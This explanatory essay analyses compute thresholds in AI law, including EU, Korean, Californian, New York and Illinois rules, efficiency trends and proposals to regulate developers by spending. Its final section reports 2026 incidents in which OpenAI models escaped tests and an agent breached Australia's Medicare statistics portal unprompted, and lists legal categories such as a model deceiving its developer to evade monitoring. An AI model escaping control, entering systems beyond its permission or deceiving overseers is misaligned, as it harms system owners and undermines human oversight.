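*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) accepts that a trigger based on dangerous capabilities would be more direct. But developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after training or release, when someone may already have misused or stolen it. Compute is easier to know in advance. A large training run takes months and ties up much of a company's hardware, so the company has to plan it and can tell a regulator roughly how big it will be.

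Compute also tracked capability fairly well for years. According to Belfield, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train GPT-2 and 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, 10,000 times as much. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, calls compute a "useful proxy" for capabilities because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks.

The third attraction was the light burden on everyone else. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and Belfield expected each to carry out one or two a year, with compliance adding a small fraction of the total cost. A university laboratory below the compute threshold has no duties under such a rule and doesn't have to prove that its model is harmless.

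Belfield openly acknowledged that his proposals assumed more compute would keep driving progress. He wrote that they would be "much less motivating" if, for example, algorithms improved significantly. His paper is dated September 2024, the month OpenAI released the first of its o1 models, which improve their answers by reasoning at length before replying.

### Five thresholds

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value. American law uses such rules widely. For instance, the Federal Reserve more closely supervises banks with at least $250 billion in assets. These are the main compute thresholds for AI:

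| Law | Training compute | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Interim figures, which the commerce department could replace | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 FLOP | A presumption that the developer can contest | In force |
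| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | A test of the developer's size | Begins in January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (2024) | At least 10^26 FLOP | Further criteria on technology and risk | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |

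The duties above these lines mostly concern assessing and reporting severe risks.

The 10^26 threshold did not come from a study of when models become dangerous, and Ball and Ramakrishnan find no result in the technical literature that singles out models of that size. Most supporters of SB 1047, the California bill that used the same figure, defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, just below Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, so it covered models that already existed when the AI Act passed. Critics of SB 1047 predicted that its threshold would come to cover ordinary models as compute became cheaper. The bill's drafters responded by adding a second condition, that the training compute cost at least $100 million.

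### Calculating a model's compute

For a language model, a standard approximation is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training procedure works out how to adjust it.

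DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

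The EU therefore presumes that Llama 3.1 405B is a systemic-risk model, while DeepSeek-V3 was trained with only a third of the compute required for that presumption. Both models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The estimate depends heavily on which parameters N counts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small share of them for each token. Setting N to the total would give about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above both the EU threshold and Llama.

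The two models also give reason to doubt that compute is a good measure of ability. DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a tenth of the compute used for the Llama model, which came out five months earlier. In its own tests, V3 still beat the Llama model on most benchmarks, including those for mathematics and programming.

### The EU's smaller numbers

The AI Act's lighter duties apply to every general-purpose model, which the Act defines by its "significant generality" without giving a figure. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. By the formula, a model with a billion parameters would pass 10^23 FLOP after training on nearly 17 trillion tokens, so many quite modest models qualify.

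This figure is an indicator that allows exceptions. A model above it that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, because its job is narrow, while an unusually versatile model below it may be general-purpose. These exceptions are sensible because compute alone is weak evidence of generality.

Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider of a general-purpose model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the firm cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That threshold is 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and 10^23 for any other.

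Few firms will come near this threshold. Retraining DeepSeek-V3 with a third of its original compute, without changing its size, would take about 4.9 trillion tokens, a third of the original number. A recruitment start-up that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand CVs uses a tiny fraction of that. The rule gives product makers the certainty they need, but it measures the compute used to modify a model rather than the effect on its behaviour. A little further training can change a model's behaviour considerably, including which requests it refuses, and the start-up would still not count as the provider of the altered model. It would have to meet the duties for high-risk systems once those begin, but they apply to the hiring tool rather than the model.

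Under the guidelines, a developer can estimate training compute with the formula or from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts an estimate within 30% of the true figure. An error of that size would not put DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.1 405B on the wrong side of the EU's threshold, but it could do so for a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations.

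### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's Act, it combines a compute trigger and a list of uses in one statute, but it is much shorter and its penalties are far lower.

The list defines "high-impact" AI as systems that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields such as energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear power, transport, hiring, loan decisions, the assessment of schoolchildren and access to public services. A business that offers such a system must manage its risks, be able to explain its results as far as technically possible, arrange human supervision and keep records. A business that is unsure whether its product counts as high-impact can ask the science ministry to decide. Separate provisions require notices and labels for generative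 AI, whatever the model's size.

A decree under the Act sets the compute trigger at 10^26 FLOP. Systems trained with at least that much compute can be subject to duties to assess and reduce risks throughout their life and to monitor safety incidents. The ministry also considers whether a system uses the most advanced technology and whether its risks could affect people widely and seriously, so compute alone isn't enough to trigger these duties. Another rule applies to developers. Foreign AI companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative in the country if they are large enough, based on revenue and number of users.

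With the triggers combined, safety duties could apply to a general model because of its training, while other duties apply to a hiring product built on it because of its use. The Act is weaker on companies that only use AI. Its duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services that use it, so a company that only uses a hiring tool for its own recruitment counts as a "user" and has none of these duties. Korean civil society groups objected to this. Colorado's 2026 law, by contrast, puts most of its duties on the employer.

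The Act's first ten months give little evidence of how well either trigger works. When it took effect, the science ministry believed that no model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria for the safety duties, although outside estimates already placed xAI's Grok 4 above 10^26. The ministry's main example of high-impact systems in current use was self-driving vehicles that need no human driver in their area of operation. It promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, so a large developer will probably care more about an official order than the fine.

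### How a fixed number ages

Suppose that on the day a law sets its threshold, T, a worrying capability takes exactly that much compute to produce. Developers then find better methods, and the compute needed for the same capability halves every h months. After t months the capability takes only

C(t) = T × 2^(−t/h)

so a model could have it while falling below the line by a factor of 2^(t/h).

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known value for h. It draws on more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, on two standard collections of text, and estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The results below apply this estimate to the 28 months between the EU Act's entry into force and December 2026.

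| Halving time h | Compute needed in December 2026 for what took 10^25 FLOP in August 2024 | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.1 × 10^23 | 17 months |
| 8 months | 8.8 × 10^23 | 27 months |
| 14 months | 2.5 × 10^24 | 47 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a model could now match the weakest systemic-risk model of August 2024 with a quarter of the compute.

Patel and Han (2026) provide more recent evidence on h in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with each combination of published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or a halving every 13 months, near the slow end of the range in Ho and colleagues. But their largest training runs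 used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small runs and much more in large ones. Efficiency could therefore be improving faster at 10^25 FLOP than small experiments suggest, and h may vary with scale.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs have kept growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a doubling time of about six months for frontier systems. At that rate, the largest runs would be about 25 times larger after 28 months, and a model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP would have gone from being among the largest to being far behind them.

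These two trends call for opposite corrections. The threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to cover every model with a given capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, but it has to rise if the aim is to cover only the leading models. Belfield expected it to rise, and Ansari reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's figure to 10^26 and review it periodically. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that fits the purpose of the policy. This is hard to apply to the EU's Act because the Act compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, which suggests a rising threshold, but also mentions dangers, such as biological incidents, that don't become less serious when a better model exists.

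### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predict text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The models were all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code, and the measure was log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

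If OpenAI found much more efficient methods, h has shortened and the EU's threshold is more outdated than the table above shows. If it mainly trained bigger models, training compute still works as a trigger, because the new models will be well above the threshold.

A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* for a less dramatic explanation that combines both. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and could apply two years of accumulated research at once while catching up on size in a few quick steps. That fits the timing of the break, and it would make the recent slope a poor guide to the next few years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may partly be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz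 thinks this unlikely, though OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. On the other side, he quotes a METR employee who believes that gains in compute efficiency account for a large part of the acceleration in AI research.

To tell whether efficiency or size explains the falling curve, a regulator would need to know the training compute of each of the 13 models. A reporting duty could provide those figures.

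### Capabilities that come from elsewhere

Efficiency gains gradually weaken the link between training compute and capability, but a regulator could in principle correct for them by changing the compute threshold. Other developments are harder to correct for because they add capability in ways that a count of training operations measures poorly or not at all.

One is reasoning at the time of use. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is OpenAI's o1, which was trained to work through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks when it is given more time to reason. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, yet it outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding. A few months later the next small model, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in both.

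Training-compute thresholds miss the reasoning a model does in use partly because each answer takes so little compute compared with training. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 37 billion active parameters needs some 7 × 10^14 operations to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, around four billion times less than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. A customer can pay for a hundred times as much reasoning on a hard problem without noticeably changing any total that a regulator would check. In *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari compares the EU and former US thresholds with the UK's emerging approach and finds that none covers compute used after training.

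The laws do count the compute used for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. The EU's total is cumulative, and California's includes later rounds of training. But the laws count an operation spent on reinforcement learning the same as one spent on pretraining, even though it may add far more capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two have roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If that is right, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, must have come from later training and the move to reasoning models.

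Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports this. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and identified reasoning models as the cause. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much everything after pretraining contributed. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a given pretraining score rose about half as fast as it did for the best such models overall (interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading laboratories' closed models. If it does, a rule based on pretraining alone would miss about half of the progress.

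Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on answers from a larger one. The small model acquires some of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute, as DeepSeek showed in January 2025 when it trained several small models on examples from its reasoning model R1. It is debatable how much of the larger model's training compute a regulator should count toward the small model. That compute clearly contributed to the small model, but counting all of it would treat a model that fits on a laptop as if it were as large as the larger one.

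Finally, products increasingly combine several models with other software. One model might plan a task, another write code and a third check the result. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the capabilities and risks of these products come partly from the combination. A compute threshold, however, applies to each model separately. Adding up the models' compute would not help much either, because two models that correct each other's mistakes may be more capable than ten that all do the same thing.

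### What counts as training?

Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that lawmakers can write a workable definition of training compute. The definition mattered less when pretraining used about 99% of the compute. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later stages of training used 10 to 20%, and they expected that share to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions a statute would have to answer.

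- Does the total include the compute that generated synthetic training data?
- If a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated part count twice? Does an experimental technique count if it added nothing?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute that customers use become training compute?
- If a covered model helps to discover a more efficient design, does the law also cover a smaller model built to that design?

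The Commission's guidelines appeared eleven days after the paper and answered some of these questions. For example, they count the compute a developer uses to generate its own synthetic data. This suggests that officials can settle such questions without a new statute. But the last two questions are difficult in principle, and the fourth now matters in practice because AI does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. The paper also warns that American states could answer differently, so that the same model is covered in one state and not in another.

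Developers have an interest in whichever reading gives the lower compute figure. Regulators mostly have to trust that figure, because only the developer holds the records needed to apply a compute threshold precisely. Ansari's survey of EU, US and UK policy in April 2026 found that all three relied on company-reported figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

### How many models are above the lines?

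Outsiders can only estimate training compute, because most leading developers no longer publish their models' size or training data. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 floating-point operations. It did so partly by looking for models whose benchmark scores matched those of the weaker models known to exceed that threshold, such as the original GPT-4. This method was reasonable, but it infers compute from capability, while lawmakers had chosen compute as a proxy for capability. As training becomes more efficient, a good score becomes weaker evidence of high training compute.

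Forecasts suggest that compute thresholds will quickly cover many more models, though the ranges are broad because the number depends on investment as well as technology. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI projected about ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

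Ball and Ramakrishnan see this as a serious drawback. A regulator with few technical staff would spend its time on models well behind the frontier, and more companies would take on duties designed for the most advanced laboratories. The concern is realistic in the EU, where the unit for model developers is small. But a model doesn't become safe when more capable ones appear. Whether 300 covered models would be too many depends on what they can do and how much work each one requires.

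A relative threshold would keep the number of models covered each year steadier. In the same forecast, a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year. The threshold would rise as training runs grew, without any vote. But a developer might not know whether its model was covered until it learned the size of a competitor's, and its duties for a covered model would end whenever someone trained a much bigger one.

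### Would another measure work better?

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. He proposes that laboratories adopt limits voluntarily, but a legislature could use the same measure as a trigger for regulation. Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it falls when training methods become more efficient.

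In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own curve and setting out the drawbacks of perplexity. Perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, whereas cumulative compute at least counts it. According to Lorica's summary of the post, Anthropic was also concerned that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Perplexity scores also vary with the test text and with how a model divides text into tokens, as Mowshowitz notes, so they are hard to compare between companies. Developers can forecast perplexity but can measure it only once a model exists, so using it would lose part of the advantage of compute.

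Bommasani and colleagues describe other possible triggers, including a model's number of commercial users and its results on tests for specific dangers, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Test results come closest to what lawmakers care about. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They argue that regulation is partly meant to gather the evidence that would settle this, so a trigger that required proof of danger would take effect too late to help.

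### First filter, designation and updates

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these weaknesses, but see a threshold only as a first filter. It helps a regulator choose which models to examine, and evaluations and monitoring are then used to judge whether those models are dangerous. Ansari takes this position in September's *Beyond Training*, calling thresholds necessary but not sufficient. This is a good answer to the complaint that 10^25 has no scientific basis, because a filter only has to be roughly right. It is a weaker answer for models below the threshold, because the filter never leads to their evaluation.

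The EU's Act provides ways to correct such mistakes. The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent experts. It may consider the model's size, training data, benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it. The developer of a small reasoning model with unusual abilities could therefore face the heavier duties. If a model is above the threshold, its developer can argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The Act sets no formula or timetable for changing it.

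The Commission does not appear to have used either power by early December 2026. The threshold is still 10^25, the figure negotiators agreed in December 2023, and there is no sign of a designation below it. This may be partly because the Commission could only begin enforcing the model duties in August and has since been busy with the summer's incidents. Those mostly involved large laboratories whose leading models were probably above the threshold anyway. Still, on the estimate from Ho and colleagues, the compute needed for a given capability could have fallen by a factor of more than 20 in those three years. If no model below 10^25 now deserves a designation, efficiency gains have mattered less than that estimate implies. It seems more likely that some model does deserve one, but nobody has yet argued for it.

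Designation also loses much of the advantage of using compute as the trigger. Officials can predict from a company's plans that a training run will pass 10^25, but to designate a smaller model they need evidence of what it can do. They usually can't get that evidence until the model exists, and often not until people are using it.

Some governments can update their compute thresholds more easily than others. South Korea's can change its threshold by decree, and the revoked American order gave the commerce department a similar power. California's technology department reviews the state's definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to plan for replacing compute as the measure, as well as for changing the number, but few of these arrangements make that simple.

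Ball and Ramakrishnan think compute would become an increasingly poor guide even with quick, expert updates, but they acknowledge that nobody has devised a better trigger based on a technical property of models. They propose looking at the developer's spending instead. A company at the frontier will have an enormous research budget whether its next advance comes from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a method nobody has tried yet.

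## California, New York and Illinois: from rules on models to rules on developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan made their proposal in July 2025, after California's governor had vetoed a bill to regulate the most advanced models directly. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, if the compute cost more than $100 million.

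The bill dealt with "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to submit plans for testing their models for these dangers and reducing the risk, and to take reasonable care to avoid causing such harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the attorney general could have sought damages if a developer's failure to do so led to a critical harm. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down.

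### The argument over SB 1047

Supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pointed out that the largest developers had already publicly promised to test their models for severe dangers, so the bill would mostly make those promises binding. Opponents included OpenAI, whose chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that Congress, not a state, should set such rules. Other critics worried about open models, because a developer that publishes its model cannot supervise the people who modify it but might have had to answer in court for what they did.

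Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that even the most basic functions of a large system would have to meet strict standards.

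Newsom was right that size is an unreliable guide, as became clear with OpenAI's small reasoning models soon afterward. His objection that the bill ignored where a model is used is less convincing for the harms the bill addressed. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous wherever it is deployed, and the person making the weapon will not be working in a setting that legislators have listed as high-risk. It would have been a good objection to a bill on hiring or lending.

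### A report and a second bill

In the same month Newsom asked three academics to advise the state. One was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The resulting report, by Bommasani and colleagues, takes no position on any particular bill but recommends a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would publish how they handle safety, and the law would protect whistleblowers and independent researchers who check those accounts. The report also favours a system for reporting harm after a model's release, because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious accident. Existing regulators could act on many of these harm reports without new AI-specific powers.

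Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) cites the report in its findings and divides companies into two groups.

A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model using more than 10^26 operations. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a short report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report certain incidents to the state. It may not mislead people about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities.

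A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain, for example, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using its models internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

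These duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

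SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047. It contains no general duty of reasonable care and sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. The attorney general can seek penalties under the law only from large frontier developers, up to $1 million per violation, including for breaches of their own frameworks. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

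Legislators had weakened the bill further before passing it. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, they responded to opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, leaving such changes to the legislature. The final law requires large developers to describe their approach to outside evaluation but does not require them to allow it.

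Newsom's two objections to SB 1047 apply almost as well to SB 53, the law he signed. SB 53 still uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and its duties do not vary with what customers do with a model. It differs from SB 1047 in the burden it imposes and in its greater attention to the company. SB 53 is a hybrid: a property of the model determines which developers are covered, and the duties then apply to the developer's wider conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described this kind of hybrid as a sensible intermediate step towards regulating companies outright.

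### New York's and Illinois's versions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, although the sponsors wanted stronger protections.

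New York's amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies California's definitions almost word for word. Illinois did the same in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. All three states therefore use the same compute threshold, revenue threshold and definition of a reportable incident, but their laws differ in other respects.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
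|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the financial services department | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Outside audit | None required | None required | Every year from 2028 |
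| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, with a share of the office's costs | Every year, with a share of the agency's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

In all three states, a developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

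New York's regulator is an office in its financial services department, which already supervises banks and insurers, the industries that Ball and Ramakrishnan use as models for regulating companies. A large developer must file a statement naming its owners to develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and the office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. The office can also write rules and consider requiring further reports, such as on what a company did after an incident. This makes New York's law easier to update than California's, although the office cannot change the thresholds in the statute.

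The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an outside audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports any material failure to comply. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

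An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its framework and met the Act's other transparency requirements. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the company sets its own standards. A clean audit would therefore not establish that a model is safe. It would still be useful, because outsiders currently have little way of knowing whether a company that says it restricts access to its unreleased models actually does.

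A developer can satisfy all three laws by following the strictest version of each duty, which makes the differences between them less important. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard. Lawmakers cited by Dougherty (2026) estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, and no leading developer is likely to leave those states to avoid an audit. New York and Illinois have also revived the 72-hour deadline from California's failed SB 1047, and Illinois has revived the bill's yearly audit.

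### Regulating companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and replace the compute threshold with their $1 billion test of research spending. A company could meet the test with either its spending last year or its planned spending for the current year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drugmakers. A drugmaker seldom does anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank. A widely used AI model constantly faces new attacks, and its safety depends on how the developer monitors, protects and changes it. A developer may also use one flawed model to build or supervise the next.

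Focusing on the company also avoids having to define when a model counts as new. SB 53 requires a published report whenever a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version. But developers change their models constantly, and it is hard to say which changes are substantial. The statute leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company disclose at regular intervals, rather than with each release, whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models, with extra disclosures before especially risky decisions.

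A company might try to avoid these rules by splitting its research between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that this would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. SB 53 addresses the problem by adding up affiliates' revenue.

The worry that a small company may build a dangerous model is harder to answer. The laws in California, New York and Illinois would not cover a developer whose largest training run was about the size of DeepSeek-V3's, however capable its model was. A spending threshold of $1 billion could miss it too. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that regulating the leading companies would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to developers far behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer. They would rather invest heavily in protecting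 critical infrastructure than strictly control who may possess a capable model, because such controls would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. California's legislature also acknowledged, in SB 53's findings, that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

Spending is probably a better measure than revenue for deciding which developers face the heavier duties. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet on sale would escape those duties in all three states, even if it were training one of the world's most capable models. The advantage of revenue is that accountants already check it, whereas companies have some freedom to decide which spending counts as AI research.

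Rules on the largest companies also do little about everyday harms. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, during the surge of sexualised images from Grok. Even if xAI met both of the law's thresholds, it did not have to report those images, because they did not involve mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The law also does not help a job applicant whom a chatbot has ranked unfairly. Ball and Ramakrishnan confine their proposal to the distinctive risks of the most advanced AI, and accept that some uses may need their own rules, like those in Colorado.

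### Duties to manage risk

Coglianese and Crum ask what a law should require once it has identified the right company. Laws usually prescribe specific steps, but to prescribe exactly how developers should design a general model, a regulator would have to foresee its uses, which often surprise even the developers. Setting a required level of performance works better for a narrow product than for a general model. A regulator can test whether a legal research tool cites real cases, but it cannot write a test for every job a general model might do.

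They recommend *management-based regulation*, which requires a company to identify its risks, write down how it will control them, carry out the plan, check the results and revise the plan as it learns more. Regulators or outside auditors then examine the plan and what the company did. Because the company supplies the detailed knowledge, the regulator does not need to predict each new use. Many countries regulate food safety in much the same way, requiring factories to work out for themselves where their products could become contaminated.

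SB 53 follows this pattern, since a large developer writes its own framework and must then comply with it. Illinois adds the audit that Coglianese and Crum consider a normal part of the method. But the state laws require planning only for catastrophic risk, while Coglianese and Crum want developers to consider the whole range of likely uses. Under their version, a developer that saw restaurants using its model to answer questions about allergens would have to consider that risk and tell its customers about known problems. This would help reduce everyday harms without a statutory list of uses. It would also make the plan much longer, and an auditor would struggle to judge whether a company had considered risks like the allergen one carefully enough.

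The three statutes specify ten topics that a framework must cover, but not how demanding its commitments must be. Fining a company for breaking its own framework makes this weakness worse, because its lawyers will advise it to promise less. New York requires a description "in detail", which may help a little. Publication also helps, since journalists and competitors can point out that one company's framework is vaguer than another's. Coglianese and Crum add that a company's efforts may slacken over time without a vigilant regulator, and that such regulators need money and technically skilled staff.

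### The Medicare breach and other incidents

Several incidents in 2026 tested these laws. In May and July, OpenAI's models escaped from tests and interfered with outside companies' systems, which the EU's AI Office is now investigating. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching health statistics breached the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* describes this as the first publicly known case of an AI agent entering a government website without human instruction. OpenAI emailed the responsible department about the breach on 10 September, twelve weeks later.

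The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor, but *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports his anger at the delay. *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (White) reports that Kwon, who had argued against SB 1047 two years earlier, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October and described new internal safeguards.

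#### Did anyone have to report it?

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. OpenAI has far more than $500 million in revenue, and its leading models were very probably above 10^26 operations, so the company itself was almost certainly covered. But a developer has to report only a "critical safety incident", and the statute recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the values it learned in training, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
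- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

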